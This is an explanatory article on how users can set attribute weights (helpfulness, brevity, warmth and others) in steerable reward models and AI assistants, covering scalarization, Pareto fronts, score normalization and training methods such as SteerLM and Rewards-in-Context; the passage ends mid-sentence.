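# User-set attribute weights in steerable reward models and AI assistants

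## What does it mean to set how much an attribute counts?

User-set attribute weights let a person state how much each attribute of an AI system's answers, such as helpfulness, brevity or warmth, should count relative to the others. An attribute is any named quality of a response that someone can score. The weights are usually a list of numbers in research systems and something simpler in consumer products.

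ChatGPT has a Characteristics menu where users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis each to More, Default or Less. OpenAI announced the menu on 19 December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported, and still offers it in December 2026. A month before the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described an experiment that let a limited number of users tune how concise, warm or scannable answers were and how often emojis appeared. The menu does not include a setting for concision.

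OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes what each option changes. More warmth makes the tone kinder and friendlier, while Less makes it more neutral at "the same response length and completeness". More enthusiasm adds excitement and curiosity, while Less makes the answer calmer and more objective without shortening it. The formatting option shifts answers toward headers, lists and tables or toward plain paragraphs. More emojis adds a few, while Less keeps them rare in chatty replies and removes them from informational ones. In the page's examples of job interview tips, the warmer answer opens with "You've got this" and the cooler one with "Preparation should include company research".

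Attribute names such as "warmth" are everyday words, and the developer decides what they cover. In August 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described warmth as small acknowledgements, such as "Good question", and distinguished it from sycophancy, which OpenAI defines as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. A user who picks More for warmth is relying on OpenAI to distinguish the two as the user would.

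### From human feedback to a weighted sum

Unlike the menu's options, weights are numbers, and they specify what an answer should give up in exchange for more warmth. They come from the way developers train language models on human judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides that training into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect people's judgments about which answers are better and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. At this stage, researchers call the language model a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

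A single score hides disagreement between people. Lambert gives length as an example: average users often like longer answers, training matches the average preference of many raters, and so the models become wordy, although not every user wants that. One remedy is to score each attribute separately and let the user say how to combine the scores. The usual way of combining them is a weighted sum,

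r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where r₁ to rₖ are the scores on k attributes and w₁ to wₖ are the attribute weights. By convention no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Turning several scores into one number in this way is called scalarization.

Take two responses to the same question, with scores between 0 and 1. Response A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for brevity. Response B gets 0.6 and 0.8. If helpfulness has weight w and brevity has 1 − w, then

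A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

B: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

The two totals are equal at w = 2/3, and A wins only when w is higher. With equal weights (w = 0.5), B leads by 0.70 to 0.55. At w = 0.8, A leads by 0.76 to 0.64.

A user who sets helpfulness to 0.6, weighting it above brevity, may be surprised to still get the brief answer. B's lead on brevity (0.6) is twice A's lead on helpfulness (0.3), so helpfulness has to count more than twice as much as brevity before A comes out ahead. The user therefore gets B at every setting from 0 to 0.66, and A from 0.67 up. With more candidate responses there would be more switches, but they might not be evenly spaced.

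The switch also depends on how the scorer spreads its numbers. Suppose a different brevity scorer gave A 0.5 instead of 0.2 and left B at 0.8. The responses and the user are the same, but the switch now comes at w = 1/2. A weight therefore has a definite meaning only together with the scales of the scores it multiplies. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points to this problem in an earlier training method. In that method, the attribute whose score varies most decides which of two responses counts as better, unless the developer first rescales the scores.

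A weight also doesn't determine how much of an attribute appears in the output. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with fixed weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One set of weights was (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and another, (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), halved the weight on accuracy. The second set gave shorter answers under all three training algorithms they tried. Average length fell from 701 to 650 tokens (the word-pieces a model writes), from 837 to 676, and from 677 to 565. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.832 to 0.837, from 0.789 to 0.778, and from 0.827 to 0.830. These are averages over the best checkpoints of each run, and small differences between them may be noise. The model could apparently write less on these problems without getting more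 answers wrong, which would explain why halving the weight on accuracy had so little effect on it.

Some researchers distinguish the trade-off a user requests from the weight that produces it. *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs* (2026) uses one symbol for the requested trade-off and another for the weight in training, and searches for the weight that produces that trade-off.

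### Weight, target level and steering strength

A slider marked "brevity", standing at 0.8, could be any of three controls.

| Control | What 0.8 on brevity would mean |
|---|---|
| Attribute weight | When responses compete, a point of brevity counts four times as much as a point of the other attribute (which has weight 0.2) |
| Target level | Produce a response that scores 0.8 on brevity |
| Steering strength | Add 0.8 times a "brevity direction" to the model's internal activations |

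Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. A 50-word answer covers blotting, cold water and mild detergent. A 110-word answer adds that bleach damages wool and that it is wise to test the detergent on a hidden corner first. If the user has said "brevity matters a lot", which sets a weight, the extra sixty words count heavily against the longer answer, but it can still score higher if the warning adds enough helpfulness. An instruction to "answer in 50 words" sets a target level instead, so the warning can be included only if the whole answer fits into 50 words.

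A 20-word answer benefits from a weight on brevity but misses a 50-word target by thirty words. A weighted sum rises whenever any score with a positive weight rises. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that work on learning with several objectives commonly assumes this of the functions that represent users' preferences. With a target, the score peaks at the target value and falls on both sides of it. This difference matters a good deal for an attribute like warmth, because many people presumably want some warmth but not as much as possible. A weight on warmth cannot express that preference, so only the other attributes can keep the answer from becoming too warm.

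Research systems use both weights and target levels. Lee and colleagues write weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model to respond accordingly. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model lists deer, ducks and other game when all the weight is on helpfulness. At equal weights it adds advice to check local laws and get a license, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses to answer. SteerLM, a method for training a model on responses with labeled attributes, takes target levels instead. A system can also combine the two. In Rewards-in-Context, according to *One Model for All* (2026), a learned mapping turns the user's weights into target scores, and the model receives only the targets.

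Steering strength is a different kind of quantity. Activation steering adds a fixed direction, multiplied by the strength, to the activations, which are the numbers a network computes on its way to each word. If the direction is meant to make answers briefer, doubling the strength doubles the amount added but doesn't necessarily halve the answer's length. The strength measures neither how brief the answer is nor how much brevity is worth. The term can be confusing because many papers on weights also use "steering" for what they do. Lee and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean conditioning on a stated preference, not intervening on activations.

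The ChatGPT menu most resembles a coarse target level that the user sets relative to a default. Choosing "More" requests more emojis than usual, but does not set how much emojis matter compared with, for example, precision. The "Less" options for warmth and enthusiasm also rule out one trade-off, since they are meant to leave length and completeness unchanged. OpenAI's help page does not explain how a menu choice reaches the model, but the descriptions read like short written instructions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* expressed a wish for sliders instead of the three options, but sliders would only make the levels finer and would still not set weights.

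### Pareto front and hypervolume

To judge a system that accepts many different weights, researchers look at the whole range of outcomes it can produce. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A response D with 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.7 for brevity would score lower than B on both, so B dominates it, and no user who cares about these two attributes has a reason to want D. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The outcomes that no other outcome dominates make up the Pareto front, where gaining on one attribute always means losing on another. In experiments, each outcome is normally a set of scores averaged over many prompts. Lee and colleagues ran their model at eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and plotted the average scores at each.

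Response C is a compromise, with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.45 for brevity. It is more helpful than B and briefer than A, so it belongs on the front, but no weight selects it. C's total is 0.45 + 0.25w. At w = 2/3 that is about 0.62, while A and B both score about 0.67, and at every other weight C is further behind the winner. Lu and colleagues explain the general case geometrically. A set of weights fixes the tilt of a straight line (a plane, with three attributes), and maximizing the weighted sum means pushing that line outward until it touches the last available point. The line never touches points in a dent of the front. A user who would like C therefore can't get it by moving the slider, but could request it directly by setting target levels of 0.7 and 0.45.

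Hypervolume measures the quality of a set of outcomes. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the measure to Zitzler and Thiele (1998). With two attributes, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point to each outcome. The reference point must be worse than everything in the set, and here it is (0, 0). A's rectangle has area 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B's has 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Their overlap is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so together they cover 0.18 + 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.54. C adds a strip of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, for a total of 0.565. D adds nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle. A larger hypervolume means that the outcomes are better, more varied, or both. Hypervolume depends on the reference point, so values from papers with different reference points are not comparable. Lee and colleagues place theirs just below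 the worst scores of all the methods they compare.

Hypervolume also does not depend on which setting produced which outcome. A faulty system might return B when the user puts all the weight on helpfulness, and A when the user puts it all on brevity. Its hypervolume would be 0.54, the same as for a system that gets both right. Lee and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the average weighted score at the weights the user requested. This average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 for the correct system and (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 for the faulty one. *One Model for All* instead checks whether a higher weight on an attribute goes with a higher score on it.

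### Following a setting and choosing one

Measures of this second kind show whether the output follows the setting. Researchers can compute them from the weights, the responses and the scorers alone, without asking any user. This treats the weights as the definition of what the user wants.

A system can apply a user's weights correctly even if the user chose the wrong ones. The user in the earlier example puts 0.6 on helpfulness because it matters more to them than brevity, and the system correctly returns response B, which has the higher weighted sum. The user may still have preferred A, but they could hardly have known that getting it took a weight above 2/3 without seeing both responses and their scores. Applying the 0.6 more faithfully would not help them. To find out whether 0.6 was the right weight, someone has to show people like this user both responses, see which one they pick, and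 check later whether they have kept the setting.

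## How can a reward model let users change its weights?

A reward model can apply a user's weights only if it scores each attribute separately and then combines the scores. Most reward models instead give one number that blends accuracy, length, tone and whatever else influenced the people who compared the responses, so a user who wants length to count for less has no separate weight to adjust.

### One score per attribute

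A multi-attribute reward model starts from different data, such as the *HelpSteer* dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses individually instead of comparing them with each other. They scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: overall helpfulness, correctness (all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence (clear and consistent expression), complexity (how much expertise it would take to write the response) and verbosity (how much detail it includes).

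Seven months later Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected a smaller set of 10,681 prompts with two responses each, each rated by at least three people. At first the raters agreed poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after the team clarified the guidelines and discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement ended at only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. A user who weights complexity is therefore relying on a score whose meaning the raters partly disputed.

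To turn the ratings into a reward model, the HelpSteer2 team added one linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the network's internal representation at the end of a response into five numbers, and training reduces the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings. A weighted sum then ranks the responses:

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

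The team picked these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on prompts from RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. The weights therefore reflect the preferences in that benchmark, not any particular user's. Someone who prefers short answers could subtract a multiple of the verbosity score, which would change the ranking without retraining.

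### Weights that a network picks from the prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model from the same month, extends the design to 19 attribute scores learned from eight datasets. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), ArmoRM's developers, Wang, Xiong and colleagues, objected to fixed weights. They argued that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when someone wants help with a math problem.

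ArmoRM weights its attribute scores with a gating network, a small neural network that takes in a representation of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. During training, the attribute scores were frozen and only the gating network was adjusted, so that the weighted sums agreed as well as possible with the preferences in ten datasets of response pairs. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. A conventional reward model of the same size (8 billion parameters) scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, with 340 billion, scored 89.3.

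ArmoRM's gating network sets the weights based on the prompt, so two people who type the same prompt get the same weights, even if one of them hates long answers. But the 19 scores remain available, and anyone who runs the model can replace the gating network's weights with their own. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes researchers who did this to produce training data, choosing pairs of ArmoRM's attributes, such as honesty and verbosity, and the proportions in which to mix them.

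### Why a weight needs units

Responses A and B from the earlier example scored (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.8) on helpfulness and brevity, and tied when helpfulness had weight 2/3. If the brevity scorer reports the same judgments from 0 to 10, A gets 2 and B gets 8. The totals are now

A: 0.9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − 1.1w

B: 0.6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 7.4w

and they tie at w = 6/6.3, or about 0.95. A user who sets helpfulness to 0.9 used to get A and now gets B. In general, the tie falls at the brevity gap divided by the sum of the two gaps.

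The score scales of real reward models can differ by more than a factor of ten. In *reward-lens* (2026), the scores of preferred and rejected responses differed by 4 to 10 units in a popular reward model from Skywork and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. ArmoRM would therefore have little effect on an equally weighted sum of the two models' scores.

According to *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), when raw scores are summed, an attribute's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. The paper's three scorers, for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, had such different spreads that equal weights implied influences of 52%, 39% and 9%. When the researchers switched normalization off, the honesty of the resulting text, as judged by another model, fell from 0.66 to 0.41, while safety barely changed. They switched it off everywhere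 in the system, so some of the loss may have another cause. The rule also applies to NVIDIA's formula. Almost all HelpSteer2 responses were coherent, so coherence ratings vary about half as much as ratings of the other two attributes. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but it would have only about 14% of the influence if the model's scores vary as the human ratings do.

Developers correct for this by normalizing the scores before they apply the weights. The usual methods give different answers for A and B:

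| Normalization | A and B tie at | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale each score by its known minimum and maximum | 0.67 | The limits are known, and a full range of one attribute is a fair match for a full range of another |
| Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation in a fixed reference set (here 0.1 for helpfulness, 0.3 for brevity) | 0.40 | The reference responses resemble the ones the user will see |
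| Rescale or standardize within the current candidates (here only A and B) | 0.50 | The spread among these candidates is the right unit |
| Replace scores by ranks | 0.50 | Only the order matters, not the distance |

The user who set helpfulness to 0.6 gets B under known limits and A under all the others. None of these is neutral, because the developer who picks one decides what the user's number means. The user then has to adjust that number to each attribute's range, which people tend to do badly when they state weights.

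Each method also has practical drawbacks. Lee and colleagues note that rescaling by limits requires knowing the range in advance, and that many reward models have no natural maximum. Standardizing within a prompt, as in *DARC* (2026), requires generating all the candidates before scoring any of them. It can also exaggerate trivial differences, so that if every candidate has between 100 and 105 words, that five-word range becomes the whole brevity scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead uses a mean and standard deviation measured once before training, because running values shift as the model changes. Lee and colleagues got similar Pareto fronts from rescaling by limits and from a softer form of ranking. This is limited evidence that the methods are interchangeable, because two methods can produce the same front and still place the weight 0.6 at different points on it.

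Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also avoids the scale problem. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system that ranks slates of items, uses a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With this formula, A and B tie at about 0.77 when brevity runs from 0 to 1, and they still tie when it runs from 0 to 10, because the change multiplies both totals by the same factor. A very low score on any attribute also pulls the total down sharply, whereas in a sum the other scores can make up for it. That may suit a user who wants a balance, but a weight no longer sets a fixed exchange rate between attributes, as it does in a sum.

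Equalizing the scales can make rankings worse. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied a language model that judges whether responses meet a list of yes/no criteria. For each criterion, they measured the gap between its average score for responses that truly met the criterion and for those that did not. They rescaled the scores so that every gap was 1. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gap often means the judge barely separates good responses from bad ones on that criterion, and dividing by a small gap magnifies its errors. Clipping extreme scores worked better, giving 77.2% and 16.1%.

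### Attributes that rise and fall together

Even when two scores are on the same scale, they may not be independent. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but the helpfulness scorer rates longer answers higher, so the short one gets 0.6 and the long one 0.7. Their brevity scores are 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the short answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the user raises the helpfulness weight to 0.8 and brevity drops to 0.2, the long answer wins by 0.68 to 0.64, even though it is no more useful.

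The two NVIDIA datasets show how closely human ratings of helpfulness correlate with other properties of a response. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation in which both rise together, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
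| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Length is a minor problem in these ratings, especially the later ones, but the overlap between helpfulness and correctness is a bigger one. Their correlation is 0.94, so moving weight from one slider to the other would seldom change which response wins. In HelpSteer, the other four attributes together explain 73% of the variation in helpfulness, so a user who weights helpfulness is largely weighting those four a second time.

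The scores that a model learns can be more entangled than that. The ArmoRM team found most of its attribute scores highly correlated with verbosity. Since the gating network's weights can't be negative, any mixture of these scores would also favor long answers. They corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity,

with λ chosen separately for each attribute so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. For a sense of scale, the same correction applied to HelpSteer's human ratings (using the ordinary linear correlation) would give a λ of about 0.27 for helpfulness. A response one point more verbose would lose about a quarter of a point.

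This treats the whole correlation as bias, but longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user needs. Lu and colleagues found that their main model could write less on math problems without losing accuracy, but shorter responses from Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were consistently less accurate. For models like these, a helpfulness score uncorrelated with length would undervalue some better answers. Zero correlation across a dataset also doesn't guarantee zero correlation on a given prompt.

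### Principles and rubrics chosen at scoring time

A reward model with 5 or 19 scores lets users weight only those attributes. Since 2025, researchers have built reward models that take the attribute as a written input. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used a language model to extract yes/no judgments, such as "code readability: no", from human annotators' written feedback. It kept only the attributes, which it calls principles, on which the annotators agreed, leaving 1,414. The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". It can score a response in under a tenth of a second. A slower version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

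In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score and rank a list of responses by a written principle. Their benchmark, RABench, has 1,002 rankings and 50 principles that were not in the training data. The model ordered 81.9% of response pairs correctly, against 82.5% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for the model they started from. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage, because it was one of the four language models whose consensus supplied the correct answers.

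The RLBFF team compared both approaches on three benchmarks. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a reward model prefers correct answers. PrincipleBench, which the team built from human labels, tests principles such as clarity and lack of repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, immediate score | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| RLBFF, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
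| RewardAnything | 83.1 | 62.6 | 73.5 |
| Conventional, same prompts and responses as RLBFF | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |

(Yu and colleagues reported 86.4 for RewardAnything on RM-Bench. The lower figure comes from averaging over subject areas instead of samples.)

The conventional model in the last row takes no principle, yet it scores within about two points of the best result on PrincipleBench, a difference of about ten of the 487 test items. All the benchmark's principles name things that nearly everyone wants, so a generally good response tends to satisfy them. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well these models serve users with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from choosing a principle.

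A rubric is a set of written criteria with numerical weights. A judge model checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of the results. In principle a user could edit both the criteria and the weights, but in recent systems users usually don't set the weights. *Focal Reward* (2026) has GPT-4o assign them for each question, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) estimates them from the prompt. The latter also explains why equal weights are a poor default. If a rubric has one criterion for factual correctness and four for style, equal weights give a false answer in perfect style 0.8 and a correct answer that fails every style criterion 0.2. Overlapping criteria cause the same distortion because they credit one property several times.

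Rubrics can also favor padding because they tend to list many things an answer should include and few it should avoid, so each added sentence is another chance to gain points. For one rubric variant, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a model to raise the weights of the things to avoid, so that an answer that does one of them loses at least as many points as the padding could gain.

Fan and colleagues tested whether a benchmark's official importance weights work better than equal weights. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights matched the correct ranking exactly more often in four, less often in four, and equally often in two. But the correct ranking in this test depends only on how many criteria each response meets, regardless of their importance, so we can't tell from this result whether importance weights help people who care more about some criteria.

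### What words and weights can each express

Under one of Yu and colleagues' principles, the model should "consider length only if correctness is equal". Weights on graded scores can't enforce this rule, because however heavily correctness counts, a slightly less correct response can still win if its advantage in length is large enough. With yes/no criteria, weights can enforce it if correctness outweighs all the other criteria combined, which in the five-criterion rubric means giving it more than half the total weight.

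Users can also use words to set conditions ("be brief unless I ask about code"), define a vague attribute, or name one that no developer anticipated. Some conditions can be written as formulas, though not as weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts an easy reward, such as one for short answers, only when a harder one, such as one for correctness, has reached a threshold. In the paper's training experiments, this protected the main goal better than increasing its weight did.

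Yu and colleagues tested several wordings of the principle on the hardest RM-Bench items, which pair a short correct response with a long incorrect one. Accuracy was 82.5% when the principle mentioned only correctness, 81.6% when it made length a tie-breaker, and notably lower when it called length and correctness equally important. They conclude that principles need clear priorities. But the benchmark always counts the correct response as the right choice, and a model that gave length and correctness equal weight would often pick the incorrect one, so the lower accuracy may show that the model was following the principle.

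A user can move a numeric weight from 0.6 to 0.7, but the difference between "important" and "very important" has no fixed size. RLBFF dropped the 13.8% of judgments marked "partially" from its data because the word could mean 10% or 90%. A weighted sum also lets anyone recompute the result and see which attribute decided it, while a model that applies a written principle does the weighing internally.

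Users who choose principles in words still need weights. RLBFF's model scores one principle at a time, so a user with three principles has to combine three scores, which can differ in scale. Fan and colleagues used the same kind of score, "Yes" minus "No". With Mistral-7B as judge, the gap between responses that met a criterion and those that didn't averaged 22 units, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. At equal weights, a criterion with a gap one standard deviation above the average would count about two and a half times as much as a criterion one standard deviation below.

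## How is a language model trained to follow a user's settings?

A reward model with adjustable weights can only rank responses that a language model has already written. To make the language model write differently at different settings, developers include the setting in its input during training, so it learns which responses go with which numbers. The numbers can be target levels or attribute weights, and the two need different kinds of training.

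### Target levels: SteerLM

In NVIDIA's *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to follow target levels using only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model practices predicting given texts word by word. They wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, which is harder to set up.

The method begins with an attribute prediction model, which serves as a reward model. The team used the Open Assistant dataset, which has 48,800 conversations in which people rated each response on 13 attributes. They kept seven attributes, including quality, toxicity, creativity and humor, and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They then wrote each response's ratings as a line of text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", and trained a language model to produce this line from the prompt and response.

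The trained predictor then labels the data for the next step. It labeled 348,600 conversations from Anthropic that had no attribute ratings, and it replaced the human ratings on the Open Assistant responses. This makes the ratings more consistent, because some human raters are stricter than others and the predictor applies one standard to every response.

The predictor learned to predict the labels v from the prompt x and the response y by maximizing log P(v | x, y). A fresh copy of the base model is then trained to write the response from the prompt and the labels by maximizing log P(y | x, v). Bad responses are useful in this training because their labels mark them as bad. A user can later ask for quality 9 and choose any levels for the other attributes.

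The last step is a bootstrapping round. The team listed every combination of labels in the data that included quality 9, drew combinations at random, and had the model answer training prompts with those labels. The predictor scored the answers, and the team trained the model again on them, using those scores as the labels. If a request for humor 9 produced an answer that the predictor scored 4, that answer became a training example of humor 4.

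In a 2023 evaluation on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total. Twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM, with an estimated win rate of 59%, although the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlap. Its answers were 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher scores. Most of the gain came from the labels. The same base model fine-tuned without the labels scored 79.7%, and adding the human labels raised that to 96.2%. The bootstrapping round added only half a percentage point.

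Dong and colleagues tested the settings themselves much less. On 100 prompts written to provoke bad answers, they set toxicity to 0, 3, 6 and 9, and a toxicity classifier gave the answers average scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. More than half of the increase came between settings 0 and 3. They tried humor on only two prompts, and the same setting had different effects on each. At every setting up to 6, the model answered "Tell me a joke" by claiming to know no jokes, and at 9 it told one. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it added a mildly humorous reminder to brush your teeth at 6 and answered "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9.

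Users can also request combinations of levels that no response could reach. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. No training example has these labels for such a prompt, so the model's behavior is hard to predict. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) also puts target scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in the input, so it presumably has the same problem.

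### Turning weights into target levels

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets the user state weights and calculates the target scores from them. The researchers first scored every training response with one reward model per attribute. They then standardized each attribute's scores, wrote them into the prompt to one decimal place, and fine-tuned the model much as in SteerLM.

Few responses in the data score high on two conflicting attributes, so the model then generates more of them. Each request specifies the maximum level for all attributes except one, which gets a random level. The reward models score the results, and the method discards any response that falls below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every attribute. It adds the rest to the training data.

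When a user states weights, a formula converts them into targets. The simplest formula is proportional, so a weight of 0.6 sets the target 60% of the way from the lowest score in the data to the highest. Targets set this way are often too low. If both attributes run from 0 to 1, weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on brevity give the targets (0.6, 0.4). Response B from the earlier example scores (0.6, 0.8), which matches the helpfulness target and exceeds the brevity target.

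Yang and colleagues instead choose the targets by solving a small optimization problem. Let zᵢ be the target for attribute i as a fraction of its range. The problem is to

maximize w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ, subject to (z₁ᵖ + … + zₖᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1.

The constraint stands in for the Pareto front, whose true shape is unknown. With two attributes, p = 2 makes the front a quarter circle, and the solution is zᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂²). As p grows, the front bulges toward the corner where both attributes are at their maximum. At p = ∞ the attributes no longer conflict, so the solution is the maximum for every attribute, regardless of the weights. To keep the weights relevant, the team replaced this solution with a rule that gives an attribute its maximum if its weight is at least 1/k, and a fraction k × wᵢ of its range otherwise.

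| Weights (helpfulness, brevity) | Proportional targets | Targets with p = 2 | Targets with the p = ∞ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.83, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.80 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.24 | 1.00, 0.40 |

The team found that the choice of p made little difference and used the p = ∞ rule because it was simpler. Under this rule, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the helpfulness target unchanged and only lowers the brevity target. Equal weights set both targets to a perfect score, which is impossible to achieve if the attributes conflict. The method therefore relies on impossible requests, which Wang, Lin and colleagues consider a weakness of SteerLM. It works only if the model responds to them with outputs close to the Pareto front. The generated training examples presumably help, since they come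 from similar requests.

### Training one model for all weights

Developers can also skip the targets and train the model to maximize the weighted sum itself. For a single user with fixed weights w, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to

maximize E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy writes, and π₀ is the starting model. The last term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It grows when the policy favors responses that the starting model would rarely write, and β sets its size. Without it, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to get high scores.

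This produces a model for one set of weights. If weights move in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible settings for two attributes, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and each would need its own training run. A weight-conditioned policy avoids this by taking w as part of its input. Its parameters θ are trained to

maximize E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y | x, w) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

where the average now also runs over weight vectors w drawn from a distribution p(w). In each training step, the program draws a prompt and a weight vector, the model writes a response with both in view, and the same weights determine the response's score. Different weights make different responses score best on the same prompt, so a model that ignores the weights loses reward.

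For a given prompt and weight vector, the best possible policy has a known form, which Lee and colleagues use in their analysis:

π*(y | x, w) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( (w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₖrₖ(x, y)) / β ).

Suppose that responses A and B are the only candidates and that the starting model writes each half the time. With weight w on helpfulness, A's weighted score exceeds B's by 0.9w − 0.6, so the odds of A against B are exp((0.9w − 0.6)/β). If β is 0.1, the ideal policy writes A 18% of the time at w = 0.5, 35% at 0.6 and 77% at 0.8. The policy's share of A rises gradually and passes 50% at w = 2/3, where a reward model's ranking of the two responses switches abruptly. If β is 1, the share of A rises only from 46% to 53% between w = 0.5 and w = 0.8, and the user would hardly notice the change. The effect of the user's setting therefore depends on the β that the developer chooses.

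A shared model may need a smaller β than a model for one attribute. If the shared model ignored the weights, each of k attributes would count for 1/k on average, while the penalty would stay at full strength. Lee and colleagues got better Pareto fronts when they divided β by the number of attributes. They also allowed the model to drift further in those runs, which may explain part of the gain.

### Weights in the prompt

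Directional Preference Alignment, a method from Wang, Lin and colleagues, puts the weights in the prompt and replaces reinforcement learning with repeated selection. The model writes several responses to a prompt under randomly drawn weights. The training program keeps the response with the highest weighted score, trains the model on it with the weights included in the prompt, and repeats the cycle. The team applied this to Mistral-7B with scores for helpfulness and verbosity, using a reward model trained partly on HelpSteer.

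Its weights follow a different convention. They can be negative, and their squares add up to 1. A user who enters 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity is willing to give up three points of helpfulness to avoid four points of verbosity. Users can't request something impossible with weights, as they can with target levels, because some response always has the highest weighted score, although the model may not find it.

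MO-ODPO, short for Multi-Objective Online Direct Preference Optimization, learns from pairs of responses. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the prompt and let the model write two responses. The reward models score both without seeing the weights, and the response with the higher weighted sum becomes the winner y⁺ and the other the loser y⁻. Training then reduces

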